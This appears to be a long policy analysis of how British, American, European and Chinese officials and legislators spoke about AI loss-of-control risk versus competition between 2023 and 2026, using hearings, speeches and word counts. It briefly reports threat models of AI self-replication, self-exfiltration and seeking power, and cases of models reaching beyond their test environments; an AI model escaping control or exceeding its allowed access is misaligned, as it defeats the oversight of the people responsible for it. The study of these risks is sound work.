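Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the US Commerce Department replaced its own AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Whether the institutes kept researching loss of control over AI is the best test of whether only the names changed. That research fits least easily under "security", so it was the work most likely to stop if the governments had narrowed their concern.

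| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and research on loss of control | Tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and voluntary agreements with developers |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office | Assessments of Chinese models, and opposition to foreign rules seen as burdensome |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus | "Safety" as the stated purpose |

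In Britain, the change was mostly in the institute's name. When ministers announced it, they spoke of weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and did not dwell on models that escape control. Yet in April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. In July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced systems under control. Both projects still use the mechanism terms of 2023. The institute did drop bias as a subject, which was a real change in remit but didn't concern catastrophe.

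The American case is more mixed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new centre, CAISI, as a break with the use of regulation "under the guise of national security". He told it to guard American companies against unnecessary foreign rules, a competitive task that a safety institute would not normally have. The Action Plan also directs CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

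But the institute kept testing models after it lost "safety" from its name, and it did so for more companies than before. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI the same kind of early access so that it could assess cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The evidence that CAISI kept working on loss of control is weaker than for its British counterpart. The Action Plan gave it a part in research on interpretability and control, but the 2026 agreements, as reported, were about security.

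### The European Union's two vocabularies

Competitiveness became more prominent in European texts in 2025. In April the European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to make the EU "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites this aim as part of a worldwide turn towards competition. The Commission had already announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and in November it proposed delaying some obligations in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The emphasis on competitiveness was not wholly new, since the Commission's first AI strategy, in 2018, had put industrial capacity first among its aims.

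Meanwhile, language from 2023 entered European law. A recital in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the most capable models and mentions weapons, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. It names loss of control as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

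The proposed delay mainly affected rules on uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, whereas the obligations for the most capable models had taken effect in August 2025. A count of the Commission's wording would thus show a turn to competitiveness in its strategy papers but more catastrophic-risk language in its technical rules than in 2023. A fair description of the EU in 2025 has to include the rules as well as the more widely reported strategies, because the rules are binding on companies.

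### China's texts on loss of control

Chinese officials began writing about competition early and still do. In its 2017 plan, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and also called for AI to be safe and controllable. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, announced two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China called for AI to always remain under human control. Neither document describes in detail how control might be lost.

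China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, written by a national cybersecurity standards committee, lists among the longer-term risks an AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. It also warns that AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 the committee issued a second version, which made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles.

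The new principle uses the phrase *fangfan shikong*. *Shikong* means "out of control" and doesn't share the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so a translator's choice can't have created the warning. The two versions are also unusually comparable because the same committee wrote both for the same purpose, a year apart. Chinese official wording about loss of control became more prominent in the same period that American wording about it faded.

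The framework is non-binding guidance from a standards body, so it doesn't show that safety overtook growth in Chinese policy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which carries more political weight, aims to spread AI through industry and daily life and sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. China added technical language about AI's dangers to a strategy of rapid development. The United States was probably not representative of governments in general.

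### The American series from late 2025 to the Accord

Trump's later orders kept the vocabulary of the Action Plan. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), signed in November, opens with "a race for global technology dominance". *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which followed a month later, links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its purpose clause, published by the White House, attributes the country's lead to its talent and to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

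The June order nevertheless gave more room to security, a difference from 2025 that a count of the word "dominance" alone would not show. It describes cyber defence as enhancing "both our national security and our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). It also provides for classified tests of AI models, according to the summary of *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President).

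The change became plain on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. The text is two pages long and says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

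- **Monitoring:** internal controls that track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal checks:** a team that confirms the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **Outside audit:** an independent evaluator that assesses the same controls.
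- **Board oversight:** an independent committee of directors that receives reports from all the others.

"Alignment" here refers to how a model behaves, a sense the word never had in the Action Plan. The clause on unintended hacking also concerns a model acting outside its instructions, a kind of danger that had largely disappeared from the White House's wording in 2025. The same president was in office, so turnover can't explain why this language returned. Recent events are a likelier cause. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

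The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, while the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord brings back some of the concern of 2023 and is more detailed than Biden's order about boards and auditors, but unlike that order it does not oblige developers to report to the government.

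Its title is misleading to anyone who knows superintelligence in the older sense, in which Mark Beall had warned Congress about it. In the Accord, "super intelligence" is simply a name for AI. Trump's renaming order of the same day gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

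Agencies have adopted the term "super intelligence" unevenly. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some were still writing "AI" in December, though the White House had used the new term for a children's competition. On 4 December, Trump defended the name as more accurate, but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

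The renaming makes keyword searches less reliable for anyone extending the American series. A search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some federal texts on the subject written after September 2026. In 2023, a search for "superintelligence" would have found mostly warnings and predictions about machines more capable than people, but it will now also find documents about school programmes and routine software.

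## Hearings in Congress and debates in other parliaments

Legislators speak for themselves and disagree in public, so hearing records can contain warnings that governments leave out of their strategies.

Two US Senate hearings show how the requests of OpenAI's Sam Altman changed, but they are a poor guide to how the Senate changed, because only one senator attended both. At the first, held by a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 to discuss rules for AI, Altman asked for an agency to license the most powerful models. At the second, a Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", he asked for data centres, electricity and light regulation.

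### Few warnings of catastrophe in May 2023

The first hearing took place two weeks before Altman and others signed the extinction statement. Nobody said "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic" in almost three hours, according to the spoken record published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Altman used the only mechanism term when he suggested testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

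The word "risk" occurs about 50 times, and witnesses account for nearly two-thirds of those uses. Most of the discussion was about current or near-term harms. Amy Klobuchar said ChatGPT had invented the address of a polling place. Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay songwriters when a model imitated them, and Josh Hawley worried about companies and foreign governments manipulating voters. Several senators said Congress had been too slow to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake.

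Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and Altman replied about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that this could happen in many ways.

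The bluntest reference to mass death came from John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to "kill all of us" and then to name two or three reforms. Kennedy posed this as a hypothetical, so under the coding rule it counts as noting the danger rather than asserting it.

Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and called this appropriate, but he wanted more discussion of what would happen as systems became more capable. A count of explicit terms that begins with this hearing therefore starts at zero and can't show a decline.

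### What Altman asked for in 2023 and 2025

Altman gave his fullest answer on regulation in reply to Kennedy. He wanted three things:

- a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away;
- safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release;
- independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

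Jon Ossoff asked Sam Altman which models the law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, but he preferred one based on a model's capabilities, such as changing people's beliefs or behaviour or helping to create "novel biological agents". He wanted to spare small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects the heaviest rules. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for international standards.

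He told Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing agency, but that one would be necessary "as we head towards artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that can match people in most intellectual work.

Altman also appealed to competition in 2023, warning that a badly designed agency could slow American industry enough for "China or somebody else" to make faster progress. He opposed the six-month pause that Marcus and others had called for. Not all the companies wanted licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and argued instead for rules on particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses.

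Two years later, at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Altman put aside his script and talked about growing up in St. Louis with a computer in the attic. His spoken opening praised American innovation and called for investment in infrastructure. It contained no warning and no request for regulation. When Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana asked the witnesses what they needed from government in five words or less, Altman answered, "Allow supply chain. Sensible policy."

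In his next answer, Altman said OpenAI needed certainty about permits for power and data centres, visas for skilled researchers, and the law on how it could train models and offer services. He recommended the approach that the United States had taken to the internet, which Ted Cruz, the chairman, had just praised as a "light touch". He still accepted that there had to be "some guardrails" and agreed with Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk.

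Altman no longer wanted the government to set the terms for releasing a model. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it", but added that it could be helpful. He later told Cruz that a European-style system of prior government approval would be disastrous.

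In 2023 Altman wanted licensing in place for the approach to AGI, which he said "may take a long time". His written statement for the 2025 hearing said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. By then he had stopped asking for licensing, even though he expected AGI much sooner.

Altman still mentioned danger, warning in the written statement that AGI will not reach its full potential "unless it's safe" and that its capabilities will "create new risk areas". But the only response he described there was OpenAI's own testing and openness. Safety was more prominent in his earlier written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which began by saying that OpenAI was founded on a belief in "safe and beneficial AI".

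What Altman wanted the government to do changed greatly between 2023 and 2025, but this is weaker evidence about what he feared. By 2025 OpenAI had more than 500 million weekly users and was a partner in a $500 billion construction project, so it had more to lose from a licensing system than in 2023. Altman was also addressing a chairman who had just said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported regulation.

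### The opening statements counted

Formal opening statements allow the closest comparison of wording, because speakers chose their subjects before taking any questions. The table uses the earlier list of competition words, again excluding "lead" and "leader". It counts "safe" and "safety" together and excludes "safeguards". The figures cover the statements as delivered, and the word totals are approximate.

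| Opening statements | Words | "Risk" | "Safe" or "safety" | Competition language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three senators, May 2023 | 2,200 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Two senators, May 2025 | 1,900 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Altman, May 2023 | 680 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Altman, May 2025 | 860 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2023, senators used competition terms three times, never about rivalry between countries. Blumenthal spoke of "Vladimir Putin's leadership", a "race to the bottom" and market competition based on safety. In 2025, senators used such terms 13 times, always about American success in AI. Cruz promised to "secure U.S. dominance" and Cantwell said twice that she was "all for winning". Cruz named China five times in his opening alone, compared with six times by all senators and witnesses in the entire 2023 hearing.

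The senators used the word "risk" only once in their 2025 opening statements, when Cruz attacked caution about AI. He complained that Biden's executive order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and prepared the way for "risk assessments".

The zeros for Altman in 2025 are partly due to the word list, which misses his references to America "leading" in AI and continuing "to lead". He used some form of "lead" four times. His written statement has three competition terms, but one comes from his describing his "competitive family" and another from his thanking the committee for its leadership.

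The companies that sold computing equipment and services used the most competition language. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre company CoreWeave, each used nine competition terms in short spoken opening statements. Su told the senators, "This is a race, and the race does not stand still."

### One senator in both rooms

Thirteen senators attended the 2023 hearing and 22 attended the one in 2025. Klobuchar was the only senator at both. She and Altman are the only people who appear in both records, so all other differences between the records are between different people, an extreme case of the turnover effect.

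The committees also cover different subjects. The Judiciary subcommittee deals with privacy, technology and the law, so its members asked about lawsuits, copyright and civil rights. The Commerce Committee oversees industry. Blumenthal introduced his hearing as the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI", while Cruz put the AI race in the title of his. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and Republicans in 2025.

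The choice of witnesses increased the contrast. In 2023 Altman testified with Marcus, a prominent critic of OpenAI, and Montgomery, who oversaw privacy and trust at IBM. In 2025 he testified with senior executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft. Those three companies and OpenAI all had a direct interest in more data centres, and the panel had no critic to tell the senators, as Marcus had in 2023, that Altman had left something out.

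If Senator Klobuchar's language changed between 2023 and 2025, it became more alarmed. In 2023 she asked about false election information and payments to local newspapers. In 2025 she quoted the columnist David Brooks, who had written that nobody could know whether AI was "leading us to heaven or hell". She also promoted a bill she had written with the Republican John Thune to put guardrails on the riskiest civilian uses of AI. One senator's remarks can't represent the whole Senate.

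Some 2025 speakers also described familiar safety measures in terms of the race. Cruz had dismissed official guidance and best practices as paternalism, but Cantwell defended technical standards by arguing that they would help the United States to "move fast" and sell its technology abroad. In 2023, Blumenthal and Marcus wanted NIST-style tests and labels so that people could tell whether to trust a system. A senator who wants standards to help the country win the race may still support much of the same work.

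Sheehy's remarks are harder to classify. He made light of losing control of AI, joking that with these executives "behind the wheel" he could sleep better despite his worries about the killer machines of the *Terminator* films. Moments later he expressed a serious fear about what people might do with AI, but he described it in terms of a race. He said the scariest thing about AI was that a group with no state behind it could win that race and "wield more power than anyone else".

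### The same subcommittee two months later

Blumenthal's next hearing on AI, on 25 July 2023, is a better test of how much witnesses matter. It had the same subcommittee, chairman and senior Republican as the May hearing. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks, and Bengio and Russell discussed how people could lose control of very capable systems. The senators were the same and only ten weeks had passed since the earlier hearing, so the much stronger warnings were mainly due to the choice of witnesses.

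Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to its clients, counted this hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year and described "bipartisan unanimity" in favour of regulation. Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy". In May he had turned a remark about human survival into a question about employment.

An analyst could show a steep decline in catastrophic-risk language by comparing July 2023 with May 2025. Starting from May 2023 instead would remove most of that decline, although the change in attitudes to regulation would still be obvious.

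### Rogue AI at a hearing about China

Seven weeks after the Commerce hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which focuses on competition with China, held a hearing on AI. The subtitle of the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025), would lead readers to expect little besides competition language.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, spoke of a "new Cold War" and called AI "the space race of the 21st century". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, agreed that Chinese dominance of AI would be dangerous, but then played a clip from *The Matrix*. He told the committee that it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control".

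Krishnamoorthi described the army as a form of AGI and said that this "nightmare scenario" should be a wake-up call for Congress. He did not want anyone to release AI, whether "American AI or Chinese AI", until they knew it was safe. He also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to align with human values and comply with the laws that apply to people.

Krishnamoorthi's speech contains no explicit or mechanism terms, because "broken loose from human control" is on neither list. Yet he warned about losing control of AI more clearly than any senator did in May 2023. He used a film to make his point, so a strict reader might question whether he was claiming this could really happen, but his proposed law suggests he was serious.

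Together, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi used "risk" four times in about 1,200 words, a higher rate than that of the three senators in May 2023. These counts are far too small to show that concern had grown, but they do show that a senior member of Congress was still giving warnings of this kind in mid-2025, in a setting devoted to rivalry with China.

The witnesses disagreed about how cautious to be. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, said that the United States could fail "if we take counsel of our fears" and slow down enough for China to overtake it. Mark Beall told the committee that people might lose control of very advanced systems. He urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure "loss of control risk and weaponization risk".

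"Loss of control" is on the mechanism list, but it doesn't appear in Beall's written testimony. Beall's score for that day is therefore zero if an analyst counts the written testimony and above zero if the analyst counts the spoken transcript. Comparing spoken transcripts from one year with written statements from another could create a false trend.

### Scoring every member of Congress

Hearings record only the members who attend. *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026, covers the public statements of every member of Congress. It used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search, to research the statements, and another, GPT-4o, to give each member three separate scores for how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far their views depended on competition with China.

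On the China scale, for example, a member who never connected China with AI would get 0, one who cited China among several considerations would get 50, and one who cited only China and spoke of a serious race would get 100. The author compared the scores with an existing measure of each member's political ideology. The whole exercise cost roughly $300.

The search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left these members out of the comparisons. Among the rest, only about 20 appeared to take AGI seriously. The post names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

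According to the post's descriptions, seven of the 21 who took AGI seriously worried only or mainly about losing to China, and six of those seven were Republicans. The other 14 showed at least some concern about safety, including nine of the ten Democrats but only four of the ten Republicans. If party made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The author found a similarly weak pattern across Congress as a whole. Scores for concern about humanity looked mostly like noise when plotted against ideology, although most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats. Focus on China was common in both parties, but the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to treat it as the only thing that mattered.

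Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the May 2023 hearing, are on the list of 21, and the author judged both to be worried about safety. Neither was on the Commerce Committee in 2025, so two of the senators most likely to raise catastrophic risk were missing from the hearing that people cite as evidence that the Senate had lost interest in it.

The scores are rough. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores and did not report how well they matched a human coder's. The author reduced noise partly by averaging the scores the model might have given, weighted by their probability, instead of taking a single answer. This can't correct errors the model makes consistently on a certain kind of statement.

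One reader of the post, who worked in politics, warned that members' public statements can differ from their beliefs and votes. Another questioned the apparent pattern of moderates worrying less than members at either extreme. Congress has few moderates and few members who are very worried, so the graph could show this pattern even if ideology had no effect on concern.

The survey can't show a decline because it pooled all the members' statements the search found, regardless of year. The author published the quotations, so someone could date them and score each year separately. But older statements may be harder to find online, which would make concern seem to grow.

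### More talk about AI in 33 parliaments

The broadest evidence on legislatures comes from Chueri and Törnberg, who collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. AI's share of all speeches grew from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of AI speeches connected with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

Together, AI topics other than jobs therefore fell from 82.0% of the AI debate to 66.2%. But the debate itself had grown, so speeches on these topics rose from about 0.87% of all parliamentary speech to about 1.13%. These estimates were calculated by multiplying the topics' share of the AI debate by the debate's share of all parliamentary speech.

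The same thing can happen to warnings of catastrophe. The example below, for parliaments that hear 100,000 speeches a year, uses the real growth in AI speeches but an invented number of warnings.

| Partly invented example | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches about AI | 1,060 | 1,700 |
| Speeches warning of catastrophe | 53 | 68 |
| Warnings as a share of AI speeches | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Warnings as a share of all speeches | 0.053% | 0.068% |

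The number of warnings rises by 28%, but their share of the AI debate falls by a fifth, so a newspaper could accurately report either an increase or a decline.

The share of all speeches that mention catastrophic risk measures how often legislators hear about it. Testing whether other concerns are crowding it out of the AI debate requires the share of AI speeches that mention it. The claim that competition replaced safety is mainly about this second share, so it could be true even if officials were warning of disaster more often than before.

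Chueri and Törnberg did not count catastrophic-risk language, so their study can't show which of these happened. Their category of "threat" covers only AI's effects on work, and more than half of the threats that legislators described concerned lost jobs and income. Another 15% concerned falling behind in the AI economy, so the category includes fears of losing to competitors as well as fears about the technology itself.

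Investment and other support for AI made up 55% of the responses that legislators proposed, compared with 22% for regulation and restriction. Radical-left parties were the main exception and mostly favoured regulation. Green parties divided about equally between support and regulation. Radical-right parties resembled the mainstream right in presenting AI as an opportunity, even though earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

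The study has other limits for this question. It covers only full debates in lower houses or single-chamber parliaments, so it leaves out committee hearings like those in Washington and all of Britain's House of Lords. Its 2026 figures stop in April, before that autumn's incidents and declarations.

After allowing for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI's effect on work as an opportunity and to support investment. Opposition parties spoke more about threats and regulation. This helps in interpreting changes of government. Chueri and Törnberg did not test what happens to a party when it takes office, but ministers have obvious reasons to promote investment and to sound confident about technology they are responsible for.

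Britain's Labour Party moved from opposition to government in July 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. If Labour politicians warned less about AI afterwards, a count by party would record this as a change by the same speaker. The cause might be their new responsibilities rather than a new judgement about how dangerous AI was.

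## Speeches by heads of government and ministers

Leaders' speeches make it easier to tell a change of mind from a change of government, because each speech has one named speaker. A reader can compare speeches by two people who held the same office to see how its message changed, or compare one person's speeches on similar occasions over time to see whether that person's views changed.

Four speeches of similar length allow the closest comparison. US Vice President Kamala Harris gave *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in London, and US Vice President JD Vance gave *Remarks* (2025) in Paris. The other two are by British prime ministers, Rishi Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) and Keir Starmer's *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

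The counts below use the earlier word lists. "Lose control" counts as "loss of control", "safer" counts as "safe", and the competition list again excludes "lead" and "leader". Word totals are approximate, and the figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words.

| Speech | Words | Explicit terms | Mechanism terms | General safety terms | Competition language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, November 2023 | 1,730 | 6 | 1 | 15 (8.7) | 2 (1.2) |
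| Vance, February 2025 | 2,360 | 0 | 0 | 10 (4.2) | 3 (1.3) |
| Sunak, October 2023 | 2,170 | 1 | 2 | 34 (15.7) | 3 (1.4) |
| Starmer, January 2025 | 2,120 | 0 | 0 | 11 (5.2) | 4 (1.9) |

Neither 2025 speech contains an explicit or mechanism term. The rate of general safety terms fell by about half between the two vice presidents' speeches and by two-thirds between the two prime ministers' speeches.

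The counts of competition terms barely changed, but they are misleading. Two of Starmer's four matches are a "race against the clock" to treat a stroke and a reference to a "Nobel Prize-winner", and none of Sunak's three concerns rivalry between countries. The list also misses Starmer's promise that Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers", his question of whether it would be an "AI maker or AI taker", and Vance's aim of keeping American AI the "gold standard" worldwide.

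### Harris and Vance

Harris applied "existential" mostly to smaller harms, but she also said that threats to humanity's existence "demand global action". Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance used "safety" five times, never as something he wanted to achieve. He used "risk" and its variants three times, to describe conferences that are too "risk averse", small companies "risking massive fines" under European law, and innovators taking "the risks necessary to advance the ball". None of these uses referred to a danger from AI.

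Vance did not say that AI was harmless. He promised to keep adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end, he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but useful in the right ones. He added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He therefore rejected safety as a priority and ignored, but did not deny, the possibility of catastrophe.

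The occasions explain some of the contrast, since Harris was in Britain for a safety summit and Vance spoke at a summit about adoption. But Vance had expressed similar doubts about AI regulation as a senator, telling a Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024 that rules sought by large AI companies might serve those companies rather than consumers.

Vance's tone also varied with the setting. When a New York Times interviewer asked him in May 2025 whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He hadn't expressed that uncertainty in his Paris speech.

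### Vance's argument about incumbents

Vance's strongest argument in Paris was about the motives of companies that ask for regulation. He said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those with "an incumbent advantage", meaning an already strong position in the market. He argued that when such a company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

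The argument depends on regulation burdening small companies more than large ones. A company may need lawyers, auditors and testing staff even if it has few customers. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million may have to close. Vance cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which he said left smaller firms with endless legal costs and led some to block European users. An established company could therefore support strict rules because they would hurt its smaller rivals more.

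Business groups liked the speech. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology when its dangers are uncertain.

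It is reasonable to ask who benefits from warnings about AI, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain. The chemical company DuPont stood to gain from an international phase-out of CFCs in the late 1980s because it was developing substitutes, and CFCs were still damaging the ozone layer. Many of the warnings about AI also came from academics with no AI company to protect.

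Governments can also write rules that fall mainly on incumbents. Biden's order required reports only from developers of very large models, and even Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have spared small companies the heaviest rules. This approach reduces the burden on start-ups but doesn't remove it, since a start-up training a model above the threshold would still have to pay to comply.

The same suspicion of self-interest applies to companies that lobby against regulation. Harris had argued in London that without regulation, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over customers, communities and democracy. By March 2025, OpenAI and Google were urging the White House to put competition with China first. Vance's theory that incumbents seek strict rules doesn't explain why these two companies emphasized competition instead.

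Some evidence suggests that industry leaders were never united behind restraint. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 of the most powerful AI executives and investors and found that 18 had not signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. But this is a weak reply to Vance, because someone could oppose a pause and still want licensing, as Altman did.

Sunak shared Vance's distrust of the companies but drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that they had an incentive to build the best models as quickly as possible, so governments should not rely on them to test their own products, and he proposed a public institute to do it. Independent assessment answers Vance's question better than either trusting the incumbents' warnings or dismissing them.

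### Sunak and Starmer

Sunak separated the dangers by how likely he thought they were. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He described humanity losing control of AI as one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and then read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

He immediately qualified that warning, saying this was not a risk for people "to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said governments had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and leading developers were themselves worried. The whole passage on losing control and extinction takes up about 160 of the speech's 2,170 words.

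Starmer acknowledged that experts "warn about safety risks", praised Sunak's government for founding the AI Safety Institute and promised that AI would be safe, but he didn't say what might go wrong. He objected that Sunak's government had focused on safety and left "the rest to the market". He wanted the state to help Britain compete in "the global race of our lives".

Discussing public services that were slow to adopt new technology, Starmer said that fears of "a small risk" made people miss a massive opportunity, and that "the far bigger risk" was to be left behind. He used the language of risk to argue for moving faster, but he was not directly answering Sunak's warning about extinction.

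Prime ministers Sunak and Starmer spoke about regulation in similar terms. Sunak asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something people didn't yet fully understand. Starmer promised to "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Labour's 2024 manifesto had gone further, promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Starmer's message on regulation therefore moved closer to his predecessor's after he took office.

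In a press release, the UK Government (2025) nevertheless presented the plan as "a marked move from the previous government's approach". New governments have a reason to stress such differences. Sunak had sounded ambitious about growth well before Starmer. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* in June 2023, he said Britain had to act quickly to remain "one of the world's tech capitals" (Sunak, 2023). The larger difference between the two men is that Sunak also spelled out the extreme dangers.

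### Biden and Trump

Both presidents often discussed AI in speeches that covered many other subjects. A rate per 1,000 words would mostly measure how much else they talked about, so the substance of what they said is more useful.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2023, Biden said that technologies such as AI held "enormous potential and enormous peril", and that people should govern AI rather than let it govern them. In his farewell address in January 2025, he still spoke of its risks for humanity and asked for safeguards. He also said that America, not China, must lead in developing AI.

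In a television interview in February 2024, when he held no office, Trump called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing there was and complained about a fake video of himself. In July 2025, as he launched the AI Action Plan, he declared that America would win the AI race. At the UN that September, he said AI could be one of the greatest things ever but could also be dangerous, and proposed using it to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

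Trump acknowledged that AI could be dangerous but, unlike Biden, did not use the danger to justify general limits on developers. Most of the difference between presidential speeches in 2023 and 2025 comes from the change of president, although presidential language was already changing under Biden, who increasingly emphasized China.

### Von der Leyen and Macron

Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission throughout the period, so turnover can't explain any change in what she said. In September 2023, in her *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), she told the European Parliament not to underestimate AI's "very real threats" and read out the extinction statement. She did this six weeks before Sunak, and didn't add, as he did, that people need not lose sleep over the risk.

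Ursula von der Leyen was already promoting innovation in that speech. According to Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, she called the EU's AI Act a "pro-innovation" law and planned to open Europe's supercomputers to AI companies.

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), given in Paris seventeen months later, treated safety mainly as something governments had already dealt with. Von der Leyen said that earlier summits had built "a shared consensus that AI will be safe", while this one was "focused on action". She said some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, but then called for action rather than giving a warning. According to Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*, she also said that the AI race was far from over and that "Global leadership is still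 up for grabs."

Von der Leyen changed emphasis more clearly than any other leader. She went from reading out a warning about extinction to presenting safety as settled, while the models were becoming more capable. She did not disown her earlier warning, though, and unlike Vance she described Paris as the third summit "on AI safety". A summit devoted to action also gave her less reason to dwell on danger than an annual address about the state of Europe.

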